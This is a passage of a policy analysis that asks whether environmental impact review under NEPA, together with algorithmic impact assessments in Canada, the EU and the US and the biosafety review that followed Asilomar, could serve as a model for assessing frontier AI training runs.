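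Some states have broader laws. The California Environmental Quality Act applies to private projects that need a permit from a state or local agency. It also requires more than disclosure. The agency must adopt feasible ways to reduce significant harm or explain why the project's benefits justify the remaining harm. The Act is a useful precedent for AI assessments meant to affect decisions, but it too applies only when a public agency has something to approve.

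### Sorting minor projects from major ones

NEPA would be unworkable if every federal action needed a full environmental impact statement. Most actions fall under a *categorical exclusion*, a listed category of actions that normally have no significant environmental effect, such as routine maintenance. The agency can then skip further study unless there are extraordinary circumstances.

If no exclusion applies and the agency expects no significant effect, or is unsure, it writes an *environmental assessment*, a shorter study generally limited to 75 pages and one year. The assessment ends either in a *finding of no significant impact*, which lets the project go ahead, or in a decision to write a full EIS. Agencies sometimes reach the finding by requiring changes to the project so that its effects are no longer significant.

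The Congressional Research Service estimates that at least 95 percent of actions get an exclusion, about 4 percent an assessment and 1 percent or less a full statement. The best count covers projects in the 2009 economic stimulus, for which agencies completed 192,707 reviews: 184,733 exclusions, 7,133 assessments and 841 full statements.

An AI scheme could copy this screening fairly directly. Small models and minor updates would go on a list of exclusions. A larger training run would get a short assessment, based mainly on tests of the company's previous model. Only a run likely to produce dangerous new abilities would need the full study. The company might avoid the full study by promising safeguards, as a road builder does by promising a wildlife crossing.

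An agency that has resurfaced thousands of roads has good reason to think the next resurfacing will be harmless, so it can list resurfacing as exempt from assessment. Nobody has comparable experience with the largest AI models, and even a small project can matter a great deal if it finds a cheap way to make existing models more capable. If uncertainty about a project's effects triggers an assessment, as it does under NEPA, nearly every frontier project will need one.

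### Writing the statement

Work on a full environmental impact statement (EIS) starts with a public notice, which must invite comments on which effects and alternatives to study. The agency decides on these in a stage called scoping. The agency must also consult other agencies with relevant expertise. Usually it then publishes a draft, takes comments, responds to them in a final version and issues a record of decision explaining its choice.

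Congress tightened the process in 2023. According to Schifman's *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), an environmental impact statement is now limited to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, excluding citations and appendices. The agency has two years to finish it and may let the project's sponsor draft it under supervision. The agency need not do new research unless the results are essential to choosing among the alternatives and the cost and time are reasonable.

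For the company's four-month training run, the notice would describe the planned model in general terms, and outsiders would suggest dangers to look for. The alternatives might include training a smaller model, pausing halfway through for testing, improving security before starting, or not training the model at all. The draft would describe what the previous model could do and estimate how much more capable the new one would be.

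The forecast would be the weakest part of an AI impact assessment. Engineers who plan a dam can measure the river first and compare the valley with others that have been flooded. The developers of a model may be able to predict its average error from the amount of computing they use, but they can't reliably predict whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack. NEPA's rule on new research would fit badly here, because no research exists on a model nobody has built, so the assessment would have to include new experiments.

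Comparing alternatives is also harder for frontier AI. Under NEPA, "no action" usually means that the land stays as it is. If one AI company cancels a training run, a competitor may train a similar model a few months later, so the assessors would have to forecast the competitor's behaviour as well as the model's. The company could make almost any project look harmless by arguing that somebody else would do it anyway.

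Public comment is difficult when an assessment contains sensitive information. A detailed account of how a model could help an attacker might itself help attackers, and companies will not want to publish their training methods. A similar problem arose under NEPA in 1981, when the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish a statement on storing nuclear weapons in Hawaii, because it could not reveal whether it planned to store any. An agency can still do an assessment in private, but then outsiders can't check it, and NEPA works mostly because outsiders can check assessments.

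NEPA's early regulations told agencies to analyse the worst case when they lacked important information. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, replaced this with a narrower rule. Agencies had to discuss a low-probability catastrophe if credible scientific evidence supported it, but not if it was pure conjecture. The Supreme Court accepted the change in the ski resort case. People who worry about AI and their critics disagree about whether loss of control is credible or conjecture, so applying the 1986 rule to AI would move their dispute into the assessment without settling it. Results from tests of earlier models would probably count for more than theoretical arguments.

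NEPA is weakest after the decision. An agency may have to supplement its study if important new information appears while it still has a decision to make. But the ski resort case established that NEPA does not by itself require an agency to adopt a plan for reducing the harm it has described. Nor does NEPA require anyone to check years later whether the forecasts were right. This gap matters more for an AI model than for a road, which will mostly behave as planned, because a model may turn out to have abilities that the assessors never considered, and users can give it new tools after release. An AI scheme would therefore need testing during and after training, which NEPA doesn't provide for.

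### Lawsuits and remedies

NEPA has no enforcement body, so agencies comply largely because people affected by a project can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal decisions. Judges review whether the agency's study was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether the project is a good idea, and they usually accept the agency's view of the facts.

Until December 2026, a judge who found a violation could send the study back for correction, cancel the agency's approval, or order work to stop. The usual remedy was to cancel the approval, but judges could choose to leave it in place.

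Schifman's account of a power line across the James River in Virginia shows how awkward it could be to require an impact study after a project is already operating. The Army Corps of Engineers considered nearly thirty alternatives before permitting the line, which began carrying electricity to 600,000 customers in late February 2019. Three days later, on 1 March, an appeals court ruled that the Corps should have written a full environmental impact statement, and cancelled the permit. Opponents wanted the 17 towers taken down, but a lower court eventually let them stand while the Corps did the study, which was still unfinished when Schifman wrote about it seven years later.

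The same could happen with AI, because a training run takes months and a lawsuit can take years. By the time a judge found the assessment inadequate, the company would have the model and perhaps millions of customers using it. The judge could forbid further use, but the company would already have used the research results in its next model, and no court could recall every copy of an openly published model. Lawsuits filed after approval would therefore do little unless a court could halt the training run at the start.

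### When research came under NEPA

NEPA has applied to scientific research as well as to roads and dams. The most encouraging precedent for AI is *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. It was willing to write environmental impact statements for individual test plants but not for the whole programme, because it regarded the programme as research whose wider effects were too distant to assess.

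The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed and held that the AEC needed a statement for the whole programme. The research was meant to bring a new technology into wide use, and money spent on development would make it steadily harder to choose alternatives. Agencies had to make reasonable forecasts, and could not avoid them by calling any discussion of the future a "crystal ball inquiry". To decide when a research programme was ripe for assessment, the court asked how likely the technology was to become commercially feasible and how soon, how much useful information was already available, how far the programme was closing off other options, and how severe the effects would be if it succeeded.

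These questions apply to frontier AI almost unchanged. The technology is already commercial, developers have a good deal of test data, and companies are committing enormous sums to one line of development. The case also suggests that assessing a whole line of work would be better than assessing a single model. Later reviews of individual projects can rely on such a *programmatic* assessment and cover only what is new. Assessors might make one in-depth study of AI systems that automate AI research, then examine only how each new model differs from those they studied. This would avoid two-year reviews of models that developers will replace within a year.

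The Supreme Court limited programmatic assessment in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the northern Great Plains. The same appeals court had turned its questions into a general test for when an agency must start work on an impact statement, but the Supreme Court rejected the test and held that the duty arises only when an agency makes an actual proposal. The AEC had a defined programme with a federal budget, whereas companies separately trying to build better AI models have made no proposal. A programmatic assessment of their work would need an agency with the authority to commission it.

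In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the same appeals court ruled on a single experiment. Scientists at the University of California wanted to treat potato plants with bacteria they had engineered to reduce frost damage, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved the plan in 1983. The court upheld an order stopping the experiment because NIH had not adequately assessed whether the bacteria might spread. It required only a proper environmental assessment, not a full EIS, and it lifted a broader order that had stopped NIH from approving other such releases. The scientists treated the plants in 1987, although the lawsuit was only one reason for the delay.

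*Heckler* is the closest thing in NEPA law to a ruling on a frontier experiment with uncertain effects on outsiders. The court faulted the agency for approving the release of the bacteria without looking carefully at an obvious question, and it did not need to find that the bacteria were dangerous. But the case depended on NIH's approval, which NIH could require institutions to seek only if they took its research money.

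*Sancho v. Department of Energy* is the clearest example of NEPA's limits. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case because American involvement was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no control over how CERN ran the machine. CERN's physicists had studied such scenarios and ruled them out, but the courts did not decide the case on the physics.

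The appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2010 on a different ground, lack of *standing*. A plaintiff must show a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The judges found the feared injury speculative. They added that a missing impact statement would not cause the Earth's destruction, and that an order against the American government would not stop a European collider. Someone who sued over the risk of human extinction from an AI model would face the same objections. A law that relied on private lawsuits to enforce AI assessments would have to say who could sue over a risk that everyone shares.

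### How long reviews take and how often people sue

There is plenty of data on the burden of NEPA, but the two sides of the argument use different parts of it. Sources disagree even on how long it takes to write an EIS. The Congressional Research Service, citing a CEQ report, gives a median of 2.2 years for statements completed in 2024, while Schifman cites the same report for a median of more than four years. An earlier CEQ study found a median of about three and a half years for statements completed between 2010 and 2018, so the lower figure probably reflects a recent improvement, and the higher one is hard to reconcile with either. All these figures leave out the time a sponsor spends preparing before the official notice and any lawsuit afterwards.

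Lawsuits are rare across all federal actions but common for major projects. The Congressional Research Service cites a CEQ survey that found an average of 145 cases a year between 2001 and 2013, and an analysis by John Ruple and Kayla Race (2020) that put the rate at about one in 450 decisions. Michael Bennon and David Wilson (2023) studied large infrastructure projects that needed an EIS and found that 28 percent were litigated, nearly always with a NEPA claim. The overall rate is low because most decisions involve routine work such as repairs. An AI scheme that covered only the biggest training runs would have few routine cases, so the 28 percent figure is a better guide to how often it might lead to lawsuits.

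Agencies usually win NEPA lawsuits. Schifman reports on a Breakthrough Institute study of 387 cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. The institute, a research group critical of NEPA litigation, found that agencies won about 80 percent of them, though the median time from final approval to final ruling was nearly two years, and 7 percent of projects stayed in litigation for more than six years. The institute's *Navigating NEPA*, which also includes trial courts, gives a median of 2.5 years. But ACUS writes that agencies "frequently lose" these suits. Both can be true, since losing a fifth of the cases would still mean many defeats over a decade.

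The Breakthrough Institute concludes that NEPA lawsuits mostly serve to delay projects. Ten organisations brought 67 percent of the challenges to forest projects and won only 23 percent of them. The institute cites the Smokey Project, a plan to thin about 7,000 acres of forest in northern California to reduce fire risk. A conservation group sued in 2013, and the case lasted until 2019. In 2020, before the work had properly begun, the largest fire in the state's recorded history burned the whole area.

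In this example, a judge ruled in 2017 that the Forest Service had failed to study the effects on the northern spotted owl properly, and let the project resume a year later once it had done so. The Breakthrough Institute also concedes that nobody can say the delay contributed much to the fire. Its medians are a weak measure of delay because they count the time until a ruling, and many projects go ahead while the case is in court. Still, the risk of losing raises the sponsor's borrowing costs and may deter some projects.

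NEPA's defenders think critics blame it for delays that have other causes, such as a lack of money or local opposition. David Adelman and colleagues (2025) call it a "myth" that federal permitting causes most delays, and point out that the number of impact statements agencies write each year has fallen by 90 percent since the 1970s. Schifman, who wants to limit the remedies courts can order, agrees that understaffing at agencies slows reviews before anyone sues.

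### Whether the studies are accurate and change anything

The evidence is old, but it suggests that impact statements often predict effects poorly, which makes the delay they cause harder to accept. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Paul Culhane and colleagues, compared 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements with what happened. Fewer than a third were clearly accurate. Few were completely wrong, often because they were so vague that almost any outcome would have fitted. Ralf Buckley (1991) did a similar audit in Australia, using only predictions precise enough to test. Their average accuracy, measured by how close the predicted size of an impact came to the actual size, was 44 percent, and it was lower where the damage was worse than predicted.

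These forecasts concerned water, air and wildlife, which scientists had studied for decades, so it would be surprising if the first forecasts about new AI models did better. A company drafting its own statement would be especially tempted to make vague predictions, because nobody could later prove them wrong. An AI scheme could reduce this problem by requiring numerical predictions of test scores before training and publishing the actual scores afterwards, which would at least show whose forecasts deserved trust.

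The evidence on whether NEPA changes projects is more favourable. John Ruple and Mark Capone (2016) compared proposals for oil and gas development in the Mountain West with the versions agencies approved, and found that the approved versions would do less environmental damage. Serge Taylor argued in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) that the most important changes took place inside the agencies. To write statements that would survive in court, they had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists, who then influenced projects before the agencies published a draft. CEQ's 25-year review in 1997 found that NEPA had made agencies consider the environment and listen to the public, but that they sometimes wrote documents mainly to withstand lawsuits.

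We can't tell for certain from this research what agencies would have done without NEPA, because other environmental laws came into force in the same years and a sponsor might ask for more than it needs so that it has something to give up. Still, Taylor's explanation is plausible and directly relevant to AI. Safety researchers at a frontier company would have more influence if the company could not start a training run until they had signed a credible public assessment. The effect depends on the company having something to lose if the assessment is bad, as federal agencies did because a judge could cancel a project's approval.

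### The rules as they stand in late 2026

Congress has largely removed that risk. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of the process in decades. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue instead of six years, and only people who took part in the public comment period may sue. If a court finds a review flawed, it can only send it back to the agency for correction. Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

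The act followed several years of narrowing. In April 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its overview of NEPA, CEQ withdrew the government-wide regulations that agencies and courts had relied on for nearly five decades. They included the rule on low-probability catastrophes. Each agency now sets its own procedures.

A month later the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and environmental groups argued that the board should have studied the effects of extra drilling at one end of the line and of refining and burning the oil at the other. The court held that the board did not have to. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, an agency need not consider the effects of separate projects that it finds remote in time and place. Judges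 must also give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail.

The ruling would be awkward for an AI assessment modeled on environmental review. Much of the harm people fear from a frontier model would happen later and elsewhere, through another person's project. A chemist who misused the model would be separate from its developer, roughly as the refinery at the end of the railway is separate from the railway.

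BAAJA may further narrow what a review covers. According to Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, the bill would have agencies consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project, and leave out any they judged speculative. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), a revised text of the bill, calls the product of a review an "informational document" and limits its subject to effects on the environment "of the United States". These restrictions are modest for a railway in Utah, but an assessment of frontier AI that excluded speculative and foreign effects would miss most of the effects that justify doing one.

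The bill's supporters argued that faster and more predictable decisions would help the country build transmission lines and renewable energy. David Bookbinder, a critic, accepts that the bill makes renewable projects easier to permit. But in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) argues that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews once a bad review no longer puts the project at risk. Sankar (2026), writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, makes the same objection in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*. Bookbinder also admits that the change is smaller than it seems, since judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits because agencies usually reached the same decision after doing the extra work.

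A second memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026), highlights a clause in the revised bill under which agencies would not have to consider scientific research published after they announced the start of a review. This would stop opponents from prolonging a review with one new study after another. It would also matter a great deal for AI, where a single paper can change what experts think a model can do, because an agency could finish an assessment that everyone involved knew was out of date.

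Congress had milder options. Before the act, Schifman suggested leaving a project's approval in place by default while allowing judges to cancel it in exceptional cases, or letting a sponsor continue work after posting a bond to pay for any damage. A bond could suit AI if the possible harm were limited and easy to price, such as an outage caused by a faulty system, but no company could post one large enough to cover an epidemic.

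An AI law could still be modelled on NEPA as it worked in the 1970s rather than in 2026, and there is a stronger case that the older version changed behaviour. But the older version also led to lawsuits and delays, which persuaded both parties to weaken it. A law that let courts stop training runs would draw the same complaints from companies with a lot of money at stake.

For now, environmental review applies to AI only through data centres. NEPA can apply when a data centre needs federal approval, as it does if it is on federal land or its builder has to fill protected wetlands. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to find or create categorical exclusions for large data centres. The Senate's revised text of BAAJA includes a "Data Center Community Assistance Program". When a review takes place, officials examine the site's effects on water, air, noise and wildlife. They may ask how much electricity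 the chips will use, but NEPA gives them no reason to consider the capabilities of models trained on those chips.

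## Impact assessments already required for algorithms

Environmental review of AI covers only data centres, but some governments already require a similar study of software. An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a study of an automated system's effects, usually on the people it makes decisions about. Officials may have to complete one before they use a program to sort visa applications or pick benefit claims to investigate. Canada's federal departments have had to do this since 2020, so there is some evidence of how the environmental model works when officials apply it to software.

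### From pollution to software

Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, made an early version of the proposal in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015). He compared mass data collection to pollution, because the collector benefits while people who never agreed to it suffer much of the harm. He proposed requiring anyone planning a large project that threatened privacy to first publish a "Privacy Impact Notice". He borrowed NEPA's requirement to disclose effects before a project starts and extended it to private companies, even when they needed nothing from the government.

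Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, applied the approach to predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), he proposed that police departments publish an algorithmic impact statement before adopting such software. The statement would compare how well the available products worked and how likely each was to discriminate, and the public could comment on it. Comparing alternatives is easier here than for a frontier AI model, because a police department can list the products on the market and the option of buying none.

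AI Now, a research institute then at New York University, turned these ideas into a general procedure for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman and colleagues, 2018). An agency would publish a list of its automated decision systems and assess each one for bias and other harms. The public could comment before the agency bought a new system, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. These steps resemble NEPA's. The framework would also give outside researchers continuing access to the systems, allowing scrutiny after a decision, where NEPA leaves a gap.

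### Canada's questionnaire

The Canadian government launched the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. The directive covers software that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit or may enter the country. Other AI in the public service falls outside it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

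The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that officials fill in at the start of a system's design and again before the system goes into use, when they must publish the results. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk. Each answer earns points, and more points mean more risk.

| Risk area | What officials describe | Questions | Maximum points |
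|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs or changes with use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security, steps against bias | 16 | 55 |
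| Total | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consulting outsiders, keeping an audit trail and letting clients appeal. A project that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points has 15 percent taken off its risk score, and one that earns fewer gets no reduction. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, sets the impact level: Level I up to 25 percent, Level II up to 50, Level III up to 75 and Level IV above that.

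For example, Canada's immigration department assessed a system that analyses large data sets to find patterns and automate parts of the department's workflow (IRCC, 2023). The system scored 52 risk points and 35 mitigation points. The mitigation score is 45 percent of the current maximum, which is too low to reduce the risk score. The risk score is 31 percent of its current maximum, which makes this a Level II system. The department therefore had to consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a summary of it. However, the department said in its assessment that it might keep the system's rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

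Published scores are hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that manages Employment Insurance work list 30 risk points and Level I. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool meant to reduce an Employment Insurance backlog list only 27 points but Level II. The most likely explanation is that officials used different versions of the questionnaire. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

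The level determines what the department must do next. Under the directive's 2023 text, a Level I system needed no expert review and no notice to clients. From Level II, the department had to consult an expert and tell clients that it was using an automated system. At Levels III and IV, a human had to make the final decision. A Level III system also needed permission from the department's most senior civil servant, and a Level IV system needed two expert reviewers and permission from the Treasury Board. Canada thus combines impact assessment for every system with approval regulation for those that score highest. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing among the changes.

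A tiered system like this would suit frontier AI because it reserves the most intensive scrutiny for the riskiest projects, but a risk score that is a simple sum could understate a single severe danger. A project that received every available point for its decision and its impact, and none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36 percent, which is Level II. A government system with such severe effects would probably also receive points for its data, but a frontier model might do enormous harm without handling any sensitive personal information. A sound scheme would therefore let one severe danger raise the level by itself.

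### The European Union and the United States

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on some organisations that use AI. They must complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system that the Act classes as high-risk because of its purpose, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Systems used to run critical infrastructure are exempt.

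The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks to those groups, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems, but does not have to wait for permission. The company that built the system has its own duties, and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

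Nobody has yet had to do one of these assessments. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but a law amending the Act entered into force that July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published in November 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The Commission is taking comments on a draft questionnaire until January 2027 and has asked for volunteers to try it on their own systems.

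*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, replaced a similar Biden-era one and gave American federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. The term roughly means AI that serves as a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. One safeguard is a written impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its data, and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. An agency must stop using a system that fails to comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum governs agencies' own use of AI and gives them no authority over a company that trains a model with its own money.

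### How well departments comply

It is hard to tell how often Canadian departments skip the assessment. The best list of federal AI systems is a register that the government published in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counts 409 systems in the register, 86 percent of them for internal use. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because many of those systems make no decisions about clients and so do not need an assessment.

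There are signs, though, that departments don't always follow the rules. In 2021 the *Globe and Mail* reported that, according to the privacy commissioner, the defence department had skirted the federal rules in using AI. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, counted seven published assessments from the immigration department. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are supposed to publish their assessments on the government's open data portal, and that some appear there.

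The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official sign each assessment and, before the system goes into use, confirm to the secretariat that it meets the rules. The secretariat would then publish a yearly summary. These were still proposals five years after the directive took effect, which suggests that the secretariat had relied largely on departments to police themselves.

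Das and colleagues read the register's published entries and found that departments wrote plenty about technical functions and efficiency, but little about staff training, how much discretion staff kept or how they handled uncertain results. They call this "visibility without contestability", because a reader can learn that a system exists without learning enough to object to it. The government describes the register as an early version and is collecting suggestions for improving it, so some of these gaps may close.

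### Whether the forms change anyone's mind

An impact assessment that no outsider reads might still be useful if it made its writers think harder. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested this on 38 university students in a course on AI and society. The students worked in teams of three or four, with each member playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative. In one 80-minute class, each team filled in one of three forms: Canada's, Microsoft's, or one from the US CIO Council, a group of federal technology officials.

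All the teams assessed an imaginary AI model that could hold realistic video conversations. Half treated it as a general-purpose product that let users choose whom to talk to, and half as a tool for interviewing job applicants. Afterwards, half the students changed their minds about which value the product most urgently needed to respect. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, while their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Some raised problems that nobody had mentioned beforehand, such as people losing their jobs.

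The new worries often came from the form. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns, and no student with another template did. Several who used the American template, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about them. So a form can usefully draw attention to dangers its designers have thought of, but people who rely on it may miss others.

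This is weak evidence about real companies. The sample was small, the researchers did not test for statistical significance, and no comparison group simply discussed the product for the same length of time. The students also had no bonus or launch date at stake, and a product manager who did might become slightly more concerned but still release the product.

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, are more pessimistic and trace the problem to the environmental model itself. In their view, officials who wrote environmental impact statements assessed effects piecemeal, and the statements came to be used to justify projects rather than to hold anyone to the predictions. The process's great strength was that agencies had to respond to every public comment. Mehta and colleagues think AI documentation has copied the weaknesses of these statements without adopting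 that requirement.

Mehta and colleagues compare environmental impact statements with two kinds of AI document, model cards and impact assessments. A *model card* is a short report on how a model performs in tests, often broken down by group. It works well for a single model measured once, such as one that detects smiles in photographs. But Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 combined several models that affected one another and responded to user feedback, so a card for each model would explain little about the whole system. Impact assessments cover a system's effects on society but say little about the design choices that cause them. In a completed Canadian assessment of a tool for reading employee reviews, Mehta and colleagues found yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate, and they warned that the process could become a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". China's filing system for algorithms requires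 written answers, but a disclosed filing on Weibo's list of trending searches was so general that outsiders could have guessed its contents.

The proposed remedy is a document that developers keep updating. It would record what a system is meant to achieve, every change to it, its scores on standard tests, and complaints from users. One Canadian assessment is weak evidence about the whole scheme, and the government added more detailed questions and more space for explanations in 2025. The argument for updating is still strong for frontier AI, since models keep changing after release.

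### Who decides what counts as an impact

Improving the form would not solve the problem that developers fill it in themselves. Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published four years after his article on policing, considers what would happen if the law required private companies to do assessments. He thinks assessments are most useful when a project's effects are unknown, the people who could estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. Algorithms meet all three conditions, but these conditions also give the company much control over the result, because regulators need its knowledge and cooperation.

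A frontier developer would exercise this discretion well before anyone wrote a report. Its staff would choose which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard to try to bring them out, and which results were serious enough to mention. Its lawyers might prefer to avoid tests whose results could later appear in court. Selbst expects the profit motive and the fear of liability to shape assessments in this way, and doubts that outside assessors would fix this, because they would depend on the same companies for business.

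He still favours requiring assessments. He argues that getting companies to consider harm early will be difficult at first, but that regulators can use the companies' records to find out how the industry works even if compliance is patchy. He suggests that regulators learn how developers build their systems and request information at the points where developers already pause to document their work. Over time, this might make engineers more willing to accept responsibility for social effects. The plan is reasonable for hiring software, where regulators can study many small failures and improve the rules, but it is less reassuring if the first serious failure of a frontier model could be a catastrophe.

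Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, then mostly at the research institute Data & Society, argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that assessors construct "impacts" as measurable stand-ins for the harms people suffer. Near an airport, for example, the harm might be lost sleep and the impact a number of decibels. Whoever chooses the measure decides which harms count, and a developer can do well on it while people are still being harmed. Metcalf and his colleagues want the people a system affects, along with outside experts, to help choose what assessors measure.

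An assessment of a frontier model would have the same gap. A developer might report the model's score on a test of dangerous biology questions as the impact, although the harm people fear is an epidemic. The score could be low because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, or because the questions do not resemble the help an attacker would need. Affected people are also harder to consult when they include nearly everyone, so technical experts with no tie to the developer would probably have to play a larger part in choosing measures.

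Metcalf, Moss and colleagues turn from measurement to power in a later paper, *A relationship and not a thing* (2022). Developers can use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from learning how a system works. They also have a reason to avoid learning about its dangers themselves, because a court may hold a company liable for failing to act on dangers it knew about. If only the regulator can question the company, the regulator's priorities tend to drift toward the company's. The paper therefore argues that the public needs access to the documents and the right to challenge both the company's claims and the regulator's judgment of them in court.

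It is difficult to sue in American courts over harms that algorithms spread across a group, because the courts look for an injury to a particular person. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police over a false arrest that involved facial recognition, but nobody could sue over the biased data behind such errors just for belonging to a group the data disadvantaged. It is even harder to sue over a danger that everyone shares, as the men who sued over the Large Hadron Collider found.

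### A known use on known people

All of these instruments depend on somebody being able to say what the system will do and whom it will affect. That is a fair assumption for a program that ranks visa applications. The department knows what decision is being made, has records of past applicants, and can compare the program's results with those of its own officers.

The company planning a four-month training run knows none of this. To complete the European assessment, it would have to describe its use of the model as almost any task a customer might think of, and the affected group as almost everyone. It also could not list specific risks with much confidence. Even the students who assessed the general-purpose video chatbot had an easier job, because their instructions told them what the model could do.

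Canada's form would give a worse result. The directive's 2023 text excludes systems in test environments, and a training run makes no decision about a client, so the company would have nothing to file even if the rules covered private firms. If a government removed those limits but kept the questionnaire, a project whose developers knew almost nothing about its effects could still come out at Level I, with no expert review. Under the current instructions, officials who do not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. For frontier AI, an unknown answer would have to count as high risk until the developer had evidence for a lower score.

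If governments instead waited to assess each use of the finished model, they would miss some risks. If a city later wanted the model to rank applicants for public housing, an ordinary assessment could examine whether it treated them fairly, but city officials would have no reason to investigate whether the same model could help someone make a weapon. Use of a stolen copy would go unassessed. The developer might also use the model for its own research months before selling it, and an assessment triggered by decisions about applicants or benefit claimants would not cover that use.

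The European form's section on what an organisation will do if a risk materialises would transfer best to AI development. Even a developer that cannot predict its model's abilities can say which tests it will run halfway through training, what result would make it stop, and who outside the company will see the scores.

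## Review of research that could harm outsiders: biology and particle physics

Unlike officials who assess visa software, biologists who alter viruses and physicists who build more powerful colliders can't name the people their work might affect, because an accident could reach people who have never heard of the laboratory. Reviewers of their work have therefore had to consider the kind of third-party harm that people fear from frontier AI. Biologists have fifty years of experience with committees that can hold up an experiment. The physicists' reviews were fewer and less formal, but they led to a useful argument about how far to trust a finding that a project is safe.

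### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried about what they might create. A gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. They largely did, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out how to resume the experiments.

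Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Researchers could do low-risk experiments on an open bench. Riskier ones needed special rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and a few were too dangerous to do with the methods of the time. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the rules covered accidents but not misuse.

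NIH, which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into conditions of funding. WCG, a company that provides biosafety review, dates the first NIH guidelines to July 1976. NIH relaxed many of them over the next few years as experiments went ahead without the feared harm. An AI scheme would need the same flexibility, because its first rules will probably be wrong in places. But regulators can learn this way only if the early mistakes are small.

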